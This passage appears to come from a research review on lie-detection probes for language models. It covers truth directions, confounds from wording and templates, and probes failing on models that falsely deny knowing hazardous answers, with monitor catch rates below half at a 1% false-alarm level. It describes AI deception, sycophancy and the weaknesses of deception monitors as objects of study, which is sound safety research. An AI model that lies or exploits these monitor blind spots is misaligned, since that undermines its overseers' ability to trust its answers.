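Ying and colleagues then trained a probe on all the types together, and it worked well on every one. So there was a general direction that probes trained on one type had missed. When they removed the general directions and trained again, they also found directions that worked for only one type. They conclude that the model has truth directions that differ in generality, which is good evidence for the graded view.

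Steering complicates this result. The researchers added each direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations and measured how strongly the model preferred right answers to wrong ones on 1,024 factual questions. The narrow directions raised the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Both effects are small. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which a test of factual knowledge would penalise. Even so, the direction that was best for reading truth across domains gave no useful control over it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that being able to detect deception does not guarantee being able to control it.

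### When the wording gives the answer

A probe can also transfer perfectly while it remains unclear what the probe detects. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies in all three subjects came from the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template. A better test would use a different format for the new lies.

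Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, controlled the wording more carefully. They studied cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that earlier tests had shown it knows. On these cases, a standard lie probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without using the model's activations, scored 0.916.

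The researchers also tried persona directions, which they made by having the model play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference between its average activations in the two roles. When they added characters who pretend not to know things, the direction got better at detecting lies of that kind, but it was mostly responding to the wording of the replies. Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all of which read "I do not know the answer." On this comparison, Llama's persona directions did no better than random directions.

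They then built a direction for knowledge. They gave the model questions it could answer and questions nobody could answer, wrote the same denial after each, and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest replies in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth.

When every reply is a denial of knowledge, the model is lying exactly when it knows the answer, so knowledge is a proxy for lying. When the model instead gives a confident answer, it could know the truth and be either honest or lying. The knowledge direction could therefore pass a recombination test that pairs denials with many subjects, yet be useless for detecting an invented answer.

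### What a developer could claim

Suppose a developer has a probe trained on false factual statements, with results like those of Ying and colleagues.

On the strict view, the developer could claim that the model's activations distinguish true from false statements of the types tested, but not that the probe reads a variable for deception. Training the probe on every type of lie wouldn't be enough to support the second claim, because changing the resulting direction would also have to produce the right effects. The developer also couldn't treat a low score from the probe as evidence that the model isn't deceiving anyone.

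On the graded view, the developer could claim that the probe works on five types of statement and barely works on sycophantic answers, and give a score for each. Predicting its performance on another type would be harder. Ying and colleagues found that a measure of similarity between two probes' directions predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), but calculating it requires a probe already trained on the new type. The scores could also become inaccurate if the model is trained further. Probes trained on other types of truth detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original Llama-70B, but only 0.62 after the additional training that turned it into a chat model.

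The pragmatic view would let the developer claim that the probe is a useful monitor for a particular threat, whatever the probe represents. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recommends matching probes to specific threats. Choosing the best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger gain partly reflects choosing the probes after seeing the results, though experiments on artificial data suggest that matching also works when developers know the type of deception in advance.

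The developer would still need to show that the monitor catches enough lies without too many false alarms. When Al Zami and colleagues set their six detectors to flag 1% of honest answers, all six caught fewer than half of the lies on every model. A developer mainly concerned with false denials could reasonably use the knowledge direction as one signal among several on the models where it works. The claim would cover only false denials by those models and would need new tests after any further training.
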